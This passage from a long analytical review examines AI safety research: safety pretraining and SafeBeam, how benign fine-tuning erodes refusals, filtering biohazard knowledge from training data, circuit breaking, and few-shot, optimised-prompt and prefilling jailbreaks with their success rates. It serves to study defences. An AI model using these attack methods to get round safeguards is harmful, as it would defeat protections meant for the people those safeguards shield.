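The preprint's text doesn't always match these figures. Maini and colleagues report an ASR of 11% for the safety-pretrained base model, a quarter of the standard model's, but that result uses SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling the ASR is 28.8%, about a third lower than the standard model's.

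They also write that the standard model's ASR nearly quadrupled after the mathematics training, which conflicts with their description of all the rates before it as near zero. The rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, a 24-fold increase. The safety-pretrained model's increase, which they call "marginal", was marginal only with SafeBeam switched on. Without SafeBeam, the rate rose by 22 percentage points.

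Percentage points are more informative than ratios here because a ratio depends heavily on a tiny starting value. If the standard model had started at 0.8% instead of 1.6%, the same final result would have been a 48-fold increase. With ordinary sampling, the gap between the standard and safety-pretrained models was 15.3 percentage points at the first stage, 0.9 at the second and 15.8 at the third.

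### Why all the models pass after safety tuning

In the second stage, the researchers trained every model on general conversations mixed with about 10% refusal examples. They included the standard model in this training because most developers already tune their models to refuse, so a new pretraining method has to improve on a tuned model rather than an untuned one.

A model that has just been trained to refuse harmful requests will refuse most of the plainly worded ones, whatever its pretraining data. At the rates in the table, 1,000 requests would produce 16 harmful answers from the standard model, 7 from the safety-pretrained one, and none with SafeBeam. Even a perfectly safe model could have beaten the standard model by only 1.6 percentage points. Because of this floor effect, similar scores are weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

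Safety tuning may not remove every difference between models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by five of the researchers behind SafeLM, found that with ordinary sampling, models trained on the rephrased text and refusals partway through pretraining were still safer after safety tuning than models never trained on them.

Harder requests could raise ASR enough to show differences between the models, and so could less safety tuning. Tuning each model on, say, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 refusal examples could have shown which one reached a low ASR with the fewest. A developer who hopes to do less safety tuning would want this comparison. All the models received the full amount, so the second-stage results don't show whether SafeLM needed less.

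### Why mathematics problems weaken refusals

One pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems was enough to bring back most of the standard model's harmful answers.

Larger models behave much the same way. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. On HarmBench, the ASR rose from 3.5% to 21.5% for Llama 3, from 9.5% to 47.5% for Llama 3.1, and from 6.5% to 51.5% for Qwen 2.5. With Dolly, a similar dataset, both Llama models reached around 80%. A different judge scored these responses, so the rates aren't comparable with SafeLM's.

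Zhang and colleagues looked for two directions in Llama 3's activations to find out what had changed. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and shows whether the model represents a request as harmful. The other separates compliant replies from refusals. In the middle layers these directions are nearly at right angles, so the activations can shift along one without shifting much along the other.

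Benign fine-tuning moved the activations far towards compliance but hardly at all along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart in the activations, so the model could still recognise a harmful request but had become more likely to answer any request. This is plausible because a dataset like Alpaca contains thousands of examples, almost all of them requests followed by answers, which train the model to comply.

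Another common explanation is that safety tuning is shallow. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* cites research by Qi and colleagues indicating that safety tuning often affects only the first few tokens of a reply. If a refusal depends on the model starting with "I'm sorry", any training that changes how replies begin could remove it.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They ranked the Alpaca examples by how far each would push a model towards compliance, using the whole reply, and compared their ranking with that of an older method that uses only the first ten tokens. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 examples that each method rated worst, the HarmBench ASR was 32.0% with their method and 16.5% with the older one, compared with 14.0% for a random 1,000. The methods differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean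 test of whether the opening tokens matter most, but it does show that examples with harmless-looking openings can do damage through later tokens.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on the data. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that Zhang and colleagues rated worst raised Llama 3's ASR on HarmBench from 3.5% to 51.5%, while the 1,000 they rated best lowered it to 1.0%. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to do the most harm. GSM8K consists of mathematics problems with definite answers, so fine-tuning SafeLM on general customer conversations might reduce its safety more than the GSM8K test suggests. The SafeLM work has not included the four-way comparison of harmless datasets that would check this.

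In SafeLM's case, each model went most of the way back to its rate as a base model: 38.8% against 44.1% for standard pretraining, 23.0% against 28.8% for safety pretraining, and 8.3% against 11.6% with SafeBeam. The comparison is rough, because the base models completed texts while the later ones answered requests, but safety tuning seems to have covered up each model's earlier tendencies without replacing them. Maini and colleagues propose a similar idea, the "Outer Onion Hypothesis", which holds that later training can peel away the outer layers of a model's behaviour, but that what the model absorbed early in pretraining is much harder to remove.

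The findings on compliance may also explain why SafeBeam holds up so well. SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognize harmful text, which benign fine-tuning seems to leave mostly intact, and doesn't need the model to be willing to refuse. When the model learns the tags also appears to matter. When Maini and colleagues gave a standard model the tags only during instruction tuning, its ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. They conclude that a model must learn the tags early. That may well be true, but the 8% model also seems to have been trained on the rephrased pages, refusals and moral lessons, so the tags' timing can't account for the whole difference.

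### How much of the gain comes from filtering?

Maini and colleagues added their methods one at a time and measured the ASR after GSM8K fine-tuning at each step. The first row below uses the unfiltered data, and each later row keeps everything in the row above it.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
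| Plus rephrased pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | −14.7 |

The preprint gives two figures for the moral education step, 23.0% in the chart and 20.0% in the text. The chart is probably right, because the safety-pretrained model's rate is also 23.0% in the three-stage results. With either figure, moral education brought the smallest gain of any addition, although Maini and colleagues write that it brought the largest. They added it last of the three kinds of text, when there was less left to gain, and it might have helped more earlier.

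Only the first two rows isolate filtering, and there filtering raised the ASR. The filtered model averaged 42.7% across nine general benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the unfiltered one, so it wasn't simply a worse model. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it, but they didn't test this directly, and there are several reasons to be careful with the result.

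Five points is a modest difference. The researchers averaged over five samples of each model's output, which reduces random variation between answers but not between pretraining runs. A second pair of models trained from different starting points could show a smaller gap or none.

The filter was also extremely strict. It kept only pages with a score of 0, which excluded pages that mention alcohol or contain the word "damn", along with harmless pages that the classifiers misjudged. A filter that removed only pages scoring 4 or 5 might have had a different effect, but Maini and colleagues don't report training a model on data filtered that way. Their "raw" data was already fairly clean, since choosing pages for educational value tends to remove toxic ones, so they were comparing a light, indirect filter with a very heavy one.

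The follow-up study helps answer part of this question. The researchers trained four models on up to 600 billion tokens each, starting with safe pages only. They introduced the rephrased text, refusals and other additions after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the training, so the 100% model never received them. With ordinary sampling, that model was the least safe of the four base models, and the 20% and 60% models were the safest. After GSM8K fine-tuning, the 20% model did best.

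None of the four models trained on unfiltered data, so *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* doesn't repeat the comparison in which filtering raised the ASR. It better supports a narrower claim, that filtered data works better when the developer adds lessons about harmful material than when the developer only removes that material. It also suggests that starting with safe text does no harm if those lessons follow. The models with the most lessons weren't the safest, so the amount of added text probably doesn't explain the pattern.

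The researchers also trained probes on each model's activations to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes did better the earlier a model had received the additions, especially with tags. This fits the idea that seeing suitably framed harmful material helps a model recognise it. But it doesn't fully explain the safety results, because the probes did best on the model that had the additions from the start, while the safest model under ordinary sampling received them later. With SafeBeam, starting the additions at 0% was best at all three stages, as one would expect of a method that depends on recognising harmful material.

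Filtering may reduce a model's factual knowledge, but the size of the effect differs between the two studies. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Maini and colleagues' filtered model scored 34.6% and their unfiltered one 35.2%. In the follow-up, the safe-only model scored 6.0% and the one with additions from the start scored 12.7%. Both scores in the follow-up are much lower than those in the first study, so the test settings were probably different, and only comparisons within each study are very informative.

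### What the headline figure measures

In the abstract of the preprint, Maini and colleagues report that safety pretraining reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in the introduction and the chart). They don't mention there that the models were fine-tuned on mathematics after safety tuning and before these rates were measured. In the version for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they add that the reduction was "on standard LLM safety benchmarks", again without mentioning the fine-tuning on mathematics.

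Used as it comes, SafeLM gives harmful answers to 0.0% of requests on these tests, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary assistant with standard pretraining. It therefore prevents one or two harmful answers in every 100 requests. A reader would naturally take the headline figures, 8.3% and 38.8%, as the comparison between these two assistants and conclude that SafeLM prevents about 30. The headline figures are much closer to the relevant ones for a company that plans to fine-tune the model further or let its customers do so.

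The headline drop of 30.5 points includes the effect of SafeBeam, which the standard model did not have. Safety pretraining without SafeBeam accounts for 15.8 points. The other 14.7 come from a step that changes several things together: the tags in pretraining, some tagged examples in the safety tuning, and the method of generating answers. Some of the improvement might come from beam search alone, since it produces different text from ordinary sampling even without a safety check, and the published comparison doesn't include plain beam search.

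Anyone who downloads SafeLM should check which version they have. *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, a page by SafeLM's developers, locuslab, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a version whose file name lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but no tags. If the name is complete, that model corresponds to the 23.0% result, and SafeBeam won't work on it.

### Does SafeLM refuse harmless requests?

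A model could get an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so a low rate means little without a test of *over-refusal*, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues sampled 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a set of requests that sound controversial or dangerous but aren't. GPT-4o-mini sorted each reply into one of four groups: helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refusing, or fully refusing. A reply that only offers an alternative counts as a full refusal. The judge's instructions include the example of suggesting how to decorate a piñata when asked about smashing one.

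In the section on this test, the researchers conclude that safety pretraining had no apparent downside and that SafeLM was, if anything, more helpful than the standard model. In their introduction, however, they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and cite the same results. They give no percentages in the text that would resolve the discrepancy, and neither the preprint abstract nor the NeurIPS abstract mentions over-refusal. They base their claim that performance didn't suffer on general benchmarks, which contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse.

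The PHTest comparison also covers only standard and safety pretraining, with no separate result for SafeBeam, so the system that passed the over-refusal test is not the one with the 8.3% ASR. This matters because SafeBeam discards drafts based on how harmful they look, and a good answer to a harmless question about poisons or weapons may look fairly harmful.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports over-refusal with SafeBeam on requests from Alpaca. Models that had received the tags and other additions earlier in pretraining refused slightly more of these requests, although their answers were more often helpful. With ordinary sampling, models with an earlier start refused slightly fewer. Alpaca's requests are mostly everyday ones, so they are an easy test for SafeBeam. Running SafeBeam on the same 300 PHTest requests would give a much better idea of how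 much over-refusal comes with the lower ASR.

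## Is the filtered knowledge really missing on benchmarks?

Attack success rates are a poor measure of whether a model knows anything useful, so developers who filter out hazardous knowledge instead of bad behaviour test the model with exam questions.

Filtering lowers exam scores, but how much knowledge seems to be gone depends on the question format. In the best-documented experiment, the stricter filter removed a little under half of the model's advantage over guessing when the prompt listed four possible answers, and all of it when the prompt didn't.

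### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models using the design of Pythia, an older family of open models. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage called *annealing*, on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. About 30% of the annealing data was academic writing. The researchers included a lot of science so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, so none of these models is especially capable for its size.

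The keyword search in their filter uses a *blocklist* of 6,178 terms. To make it, they had a larger language model extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers on subjects related to biological threats, then kept the terms that were relatively rare in general biology papers. The filter flags any document that contains at least two blocklist terms. Many of the terms are names of viruses or laboratory materials, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the filter flags many harmless documents.

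On a set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of its targets, the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Targets made up more than a third of that set. They are much rarer on the open web, so the share of correct flags there is presumably far lower.

To be cautious, the researchers set the classifier that checks the flagged documents to remove a document if any part of it has an estimated chance of just over 1% of belonging to the target.

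The *strong filter* does not use the classifier. It removed 9.36% of annealing documents, slightly more than the share it removed from the pretraining data. The *weak filter* treats the pretraining data in the same way and uses the classifier only for annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The names are a little misleading, since both filtered models were trained on the same kind of text for the first 500 billion tokens.

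### What WMDP-Bio can measure

WMDP-Bio, the usual test of proxy knowledge in biology, contains 1,273 four-option questions. Because the answers are harmless, researchers can publish their models and scores without revealing what the models know about weapons.

A low score on such a proxy is somewhat reassuring, because a model ignorant of the neighbouring subjects is probably ignorant of the dangerous ones too. But a high score doesn't show that a model could help anyone build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this might take other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools.

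The filter's blocklist also came from papers that the creators of WMDP-Bio had collected, including the papers behind the test questions. The experiment therefore measures how well filtering works when the developer knows almost exactly what the test will cover. A developer trying to remove truly hazardous knowledge would know less precisely what to look for, and might miss more of it.

### Questions a model can guess

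The 46% that comes from always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio is higher than either filtered model's score on the full test.

To find the questions that were easiest to guess, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four answer options without the question. The models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. The researchers classed the 405 questions that all three models got right as guessable, and they call the remaining 868 the *robust* subset.

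| Questions | Number | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| Guessable from the options | 405 | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

Corrected for chance, the share of knowledge that a filter removed is

share removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − 25)

For the strong filter on all questions, this gives

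(52.79 − 39.91) / (52.79 − 25) = 12.88 / 27.79 ≈ 0.46

and on the robust subset

(43.20 − 34.68) / (43.20 − 25) = 8.52 / 18.20 ≈ 0.47

The strong filter removed a little under half of the model's advantage over guessing, whether or not the guessable questions were included. This is surprising because a biology filter should hardly have affected the guessable questions if they needed only test-taking tricks, but the strong filter removed half of the model's advantage on those questions too.

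Some of these questions probably require knowledge. When four options are statements about a virus and only one is true, a model that knows some virology can pick it without seeing the question. "Guessable" questions therefore include both carelessly worded ones and ones that a well-informed model can answer from the options alone.

The robust subset may also be easier to guess than it looks, because it excludes only the questions that *all three* models answered correctly from the options alone. Llama 3.3, one of the three, got 54.67% of the full set right this way, or 696 questions. Subtracting the 405 excluded questions leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% and 26.8% for the other two models.

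These models are larger and know more biology than the filtered ones, so their scores aren't a proper baseline for a model that knows nothing. But they do suggest that 25% is too low. If the real floor on the robust subset were 30%, the strong filter would have removed

(43.20 − 34.68) / (43.20 − 30) ≈ 0.65

or about two thirds of the advantage, from exactly the same scores.

### Hiding the options

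A *cloze* test avoids some of this guesswork by not showing the options. The researchers give the model the question, then measure the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the researchers adjust for length by using the average log probability per token. Suppose a three-token answer has a total log probability of −6 and an eight-token answer has a total of −8. The averages are −2 and −1, so the longer answer scores higher, although its total is lower.

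Some questions don't work in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 such questions. On the remaining 1,076, the unfiltered model scored 36.34%, the weak-filter model 26.77% and the strong-filter model 24.44%. By the same formula, the weak filter removed 84% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, and the strong filter removed all of it, since its model did no better than guessing.

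The same filter therefore seems to remove about half of the knowledge when tested in one format and all of it in another. A model that can see the options can use partial knowledge to rule some out. Similarly, someone who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan may still pick it from a list of four by ruling out cities in other countries. The cloze test doesn't measure that kind of partial knowledge, because the model can't compare the answers.

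This makes the cloze test harder for every model, including the unfiltered one, which beat chance by only 11 points. Such a small margin risks a floor effect, where the filtered models may have learned fragments of the knowledge that the test is too hard to detect.

The filtered models' multiple-choice scores of around 34% on the robust subset are well above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference could come from knowledge in documents that the filter missed, general biology that helps to rule out wrong options, or clues in the wording. The scores of the models that saw only the options suggest that clues account for a good part of it.

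In a blog post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters brought WMDP-Bio scores down to "near-random chance". That's true of the cloze test but not of the multiple-choice test. They are more careful in the version they published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, where they claim chance-level performance only for cloze prompts.

### How much could be luck?

A score on 868 questions is only an estimate, since a different 868 questions on the same subjects would give a slightly different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. For the strong-filter model it is

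√(0.347 × 0.653 / 868) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The unfiltered model's is about 1.7. The difference of 8.5 points between them has a standard error of about 2.3, so it is too large to be an accident of which questions the test contains.

The *share* removed is much less certain, because it is one uncertain number divided by another. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 47% could plausibly be anything from 27% to 67%. The real range is probably somewhat narrower because both models answered the same questions, but the estimate is still only precise enough to say "about half".

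Which filter gives the lower score also depends on the test. The strong filter does on the full set of questions and on the cloze test, but the weak filter does on the robust subset. The gap on that subset is 0.8 points, or seven questions out of 868, which is far too small to show which filter is better. The only sizeable gap is on the guessable questions, where the weak-filter model scored nearly 8 points higher. Its annealing data contained more harmless biology, which may have helped it spot implausible options.

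Chance differences between training runs can also affect scores. O'Brien and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but they trained four models with different combinations of their filters, which is nearly as useful. The table shows the results, including two measures of general ability: MMLU, an academic test, and LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust subset | Cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA |
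|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 47.08% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 47.29% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 54.05% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 51.81% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 48.86% |

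All four filtered models scored at least 6 points below the unfiltered one on the robust subset and at least 9 points below it on the cloze test. All four are unlikely to have done so by chance.

Some figures here differ slightly from those in the earlier table, although they describe the same models. For example, the strong-filter model scores 35.37% on the robust subset instead of 34.68%, which would lower the share removed from 47% to 42%. The strong filter's scores in the earlier table are also slightly inconsistent, since its results on the two subsets imply 39.3% on all questions, not 39.91%. These discrepancies are all well within the margin of error.

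### Did the filtered models just need practice?

Answering multiple-choice questions is partly a skill of its own. A filter that removes biology papers may also remove biology quizzes, and a model trained on fewer quizzes might score poorly on a multiple-choice benchmark for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of biology.

To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model improved from 43.55% to 45.62%, and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about two points, so the gap stayed at just under 10 points.

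This control makes unfamiliarity with the format an unlikely explanation. It can't show that the knowledge is completely absent, because exam practice is a fairly weak way to elicit what a model knows. Training on the filtered papers themselves is a much stronger test, and the filtered models did learn some of the missing material that way.

### Circuit breaking, the rival method

A developer could instead train on everything and suppress the hazardous knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which earlier researchers had found to be one of the best ways to do this.

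Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable weights at several depths in a finished model (six in this case). Training aims to keep the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text while moving them at right angles to the original activations on hazardous text. The later parts of the model then receive activations with no simple relation to the ones they learned to use, so the output on the hazardous subject becomes incoherent.

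The researchers also tried a version with *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the model's activations in whatever way best provokes the unwanted answers and trains the model to withstand the disturbance. This made little difference on ordinary test questions.

Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on the robust subset and slightly less on the cloze questions. Both methods had similarly small effects on general ability. Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models gave about the same scores on ordinary questions as either method alone.

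The benchmark alone gives a developer little reason to filter, because circuit breaking produces similar scores and doesn't require training a new model from scratch, which takes about five days on 128 H100 chips. But the benchmark can't distinguish a model that never learned the material from one that learned it and can no longer use it. Further training can distinguish them, because it quickly restores knowledge that circuit breaking has only suppressed, even when the training text has nothing to do with biology.

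### What happened to the rest of the model's knowledge?

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. Neither filter changed scores by more than a point on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense.

The weak-filter model averaged 57.88% across these three tests and LAMBADA, compared with 56.05% for the unfiltered model. Nearly all of that improvement came from LAMBADA, on which it scored 7 points higher. LAMBADA seems to be an erratic measure for these models, since the extra practice at multiple-choice questions raised their scores on it by 8 to 10 points. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.2% and 59.0%, so it's safer to conclude that the weak filter did no general harm than that it helped.

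Filtering is most likely to unintentionally remove knowledge of harmless biology, because it shares so much vocabulary with the target. O'Brien and colleagues measured high-school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU, and they claim no overall loss only for abilities outside biology. That limit is sensible because their blocklist flags any document that mentions bioinformatics and one other listed term. A hospital or a biology department would want to see the biology scores before choosing one of these models.

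The researchers were surprised that removing almost a tenth of the documents did so little damage, and concluded in their blog post that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may be right for models of this size and these four benchmarks. But a standard benchmark has few questions about any one specialist field, so it could easily miss a gap in a field like veterinary virology.

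### Anthropic's smaller effect

The filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic removed a smaller share of the model's advantage over guessing, about 33%. They report a margin of ±0.4 points on each accuracy score. If those margins are standard errors, the share removed could plausibly be between 22% and 44%.

This result came from one of several thresholds, and a developer who picks a threshold after seeing the test results will tend to pick one whose result looks good partly by chance. Repeating the test on new questions would show whether the 33% can be reproduced.

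At that threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, programming or even ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisier, and performance appeared to improve at some thresholds and worsen at others.

The gap between their 33% and the 46% for the strong filter doesn't show that the crude keyword list worked better. The formula puts the results on the same scale, but it doesn't correct for other differences between the studies. The unfiltered model in Anthropic's study was only 8.7 points above chance, compared with 27.8 for O'Brien and colleagues' model, and the two groups used different questions, training data and definitions of what to remove. Chen and colleagues also don't mention taking out guessable questions.

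Both filters were linked to the WMDP benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose among their classifiers partly by how well they recognised dangerous documents. They had produced these documents by having a version of Claude without the usual refusals answer WMDP questions. This is a weaker link than building a blocklist from the source papers, but it could still have favoured a classifier that suited the benchmark.

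### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long article on farming because of one paragraph about a disease or keep that paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi, a researcher at Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, who led the development of GPT-2, filtered individual tokens to avoid this choice.

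They tried two versions. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each unwanted token with a blank placeholder. This makes sentences harder to read but gives the model less chance to pick up the subject indirectly.

Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine instead and tried to keep biology. This is a demanding test of precision because the two subjects overlap so much.

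The classifier has to judge each token in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer problem. Labelling millions of tokens by hand wasn't practical, so Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often describe in a few words. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let the whole phrase "insert the catheter" count as medical, not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training data.

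After training in how to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, one from India and one from the United States. Token filtering lowered scores on the American exam and on MMLU's medical questions more than document filtering did. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores outside biology and medicine didn't change.

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted medical text and worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match it. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

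The two methods differ by a factor of more than 200 on this measure, but the models score near chance on both exams with either method, another instance of the floor effect.

The figure of 7,000 also needs caution, because it may make the model look more ignorant than it is. It is based on how well the model predicts medical words, which token filtering stops the model from practising. Rathi and Radford recognise this problem, at least for loss masking, so they also tested the models on exams and open questions.

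The open questions were health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and a language model judged the answers. According to the preprint's main text, the token-filtered models' answers were 10 times less likely to be correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. The chart caption gives these figures as up to 20 times and 3 times. Document filtering had a smaller effect. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then got stuck repeating the word "bacteria".

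That is better evidence of missing knowledge than an exam score near 25%, because the model had no options to choose from and could have shown partial knowledge in any form. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with each increase in model size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter.

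## Do filtered models resist jailbreak prompts better?

Multiple-choice benchmarks use plainly worded questions, but someone who wants a dangerous answer can word the prompt however they like. Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data makes a model more resistant to jailbreak prompts. The evidence that filtering out examples of harmful behaviour helps is much weaker, and in one test the filtered model was considerably easier to jailbreak than the unfiltered one. The results also depend on how researchers decide whether a jailbreak has worked.

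### Three kinds of attack

The attacks in this section don't change the model's weights and take place in a single exchange. In a *few-shot attack*, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of questions or requests answered the way he wants. In an *optimised-prompt attack*, he adds a string of text, usually gibberish, that a program found by searching for text that makes the unwanted answer more likely. In a *prefilling attack*, he writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there.

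These attacks need different levels of access. Anyone can paste examples into a prompt, but prefilling requires either a copy of the model or a service that lets customers write the start of its reply. The usual search program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs the model's weights to calculate how changes to the string would affect the output. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues assume that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's paid services, yet they test it with GCG. Their GCG results therefore describe a stronger attacker than the one they assume, unless that attacker can find a string on another model that also works on this one.

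### Prompts against missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tried few-shot and optimised prompts on their biology models. The few-shot prompts included other questions with their correct answers. For the optimised prompts, they searched for a single string that would help with all the questions. "Jailbreak" is a slightly odd word for this, because the models had no safety tuning, so they had no refusals to get around. The researchers measured an attack's success by how much it increased the number of correct answers.

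Filtering made the models more resistant to both few-shot and optimised jailbreak prompts, especially on the cloze test, which omits the answer options. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, resisted few-shot prompts better than filtering did, but was worse on average against optimised prompts.

The optimised-prompt result makes sense because circuit breaking disrupts access to knowledge that is still in the model. A search may find a string that restores some of that access, but a filtered model has much less of that knowledge to recover.

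The few-shot result is harder to explain. Perhaps the examples make circuit breaking more effective because they add hazardous biology to the prompt, the kind of text that triggers the method. A filtered model processes the examples normally and may learn something useful from them, even if only how to approach such questions. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did apply circuit breaking to the filtered models. The combination resisted few-shot prompts better than filtering alone and did about as well on the other tests.

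A model can also work out harmful answers after a filter has removed every harmful statement from its training data. Li and colleagues showed this in an artificial world of invented drugs and health effects, where they controlled everything the model read. They counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it, since a poisoner would look for a drug this way. They counted statements that started from the drug as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects.

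Suppose the training text includes "drug B leads to heart failure" and "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A", but the filter removes "heart failure can be caused by drug B". A model can learn the fact from the first sentence and how to state the effect before the drug from the second, then combine them to produce the claim that was removed.

The researchers trained small models of 135 million parameters on this text, then taught them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. When the researchers prefilled the start of the reply, the filtered model named a correct drug for 30.6% of the harmful questions. A model trained on text with the harmful statements rewritten as warnings, instead of removed, did so for 43.0%.

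A stricter filter, which removed every mention of a dangerous effect, brought the rate close to zero. It also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of this drop was the intended effect of the filter, because some of the legitimate questions were about dangerous side effects and the filter had removed the answers. Li and colleagues, however, present the drop as a drawback of filtering so heavily.

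This artificial world makes the inference about as easy as it could be. Real hazardous work requires many facts and considerable skill, and a model is less likely to reconstruct them from harmless text. Still, the experiment is a reason to prefer filters that remove a whole subject, like the keyword blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues, over filters that remove only openly harmful instructions. The blocklist removes a paper on a virus whether the paper is about causing disease or preventing it.

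### Prompts against harmful behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues also tested two instruction-tuned models from the SafeLM project, to see whether filtering protects against bad behaviour as well as it protects against hazardous knowledge. One was the standard model, and the other was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content.

They don't describe the second model any further, so it could have been the version trained only on the safest pages or one also trained on rewritten pages and refusal dialogues. The difference matters because only the versions with added material did better than the standard model in the SafeLM project's own tests.

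The researchers tested their attacks on both models using 250 harmful requests that they hadn't used to build the attacks. The examples in the few-shot prompts were harmful requests with harmful answers. GPT-4o graded each reply on whether it refused and how correct and specific it was, so a model couldn't get the highest marks just by agreeing to help.

The filtered model was much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts than the unfiltered one, although the two did about equally well on general benchmarks. Both resisted the optimised prompts fairly well, even after the researchers tuned the attack.

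O'Brien and colleagues explain this with their distinction between propensities and knowledge. A model can learn the style of a compliant answer from a few examples, even if it never saw that style in pretraining, but a few examples can't supply all the facts needed to answer a virology question.

That explains why filtering might not help, but not why it would make a model more vulnerable. To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues use a suggestion from the SafeLM and toxic-data studies that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiment compared only one pair of small models, which may have differed in more than filtering. They also warn against assuming that the result would hold for large models.

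The researchers also tried adding corrections to both models. Circuit breaking worked for these models too. They also trained the models on answers that agree to a harmful request but get the details wrong. This was meant to make a jailbroken model give useless instructions, but it mostly failed.

### Does toxic training data help?

If a model needs to have seen bad behaviour to resist it, a model trained on toxic text should be harder to jailbreak. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues tested this with their clean model and the one trained on 10% toxic text from 4chan. They ran the GCG jailbreak attack on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without strongly steering the models away from toxicity.

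| Training data | ASR without steering | ASR with strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% toxic | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, the two models were about equally vulnerable. Neither had any safety tuning, so they probably had little tendency to refuse, and the optimised string may have contributed very little to the 80%. The researchers don't report how often the models answered the same requests without the string.

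With strong steering, the toxic-data model gave in to 77 of the 200 requests and the clean model to 92. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 7.5 percentage points has a standard error of

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

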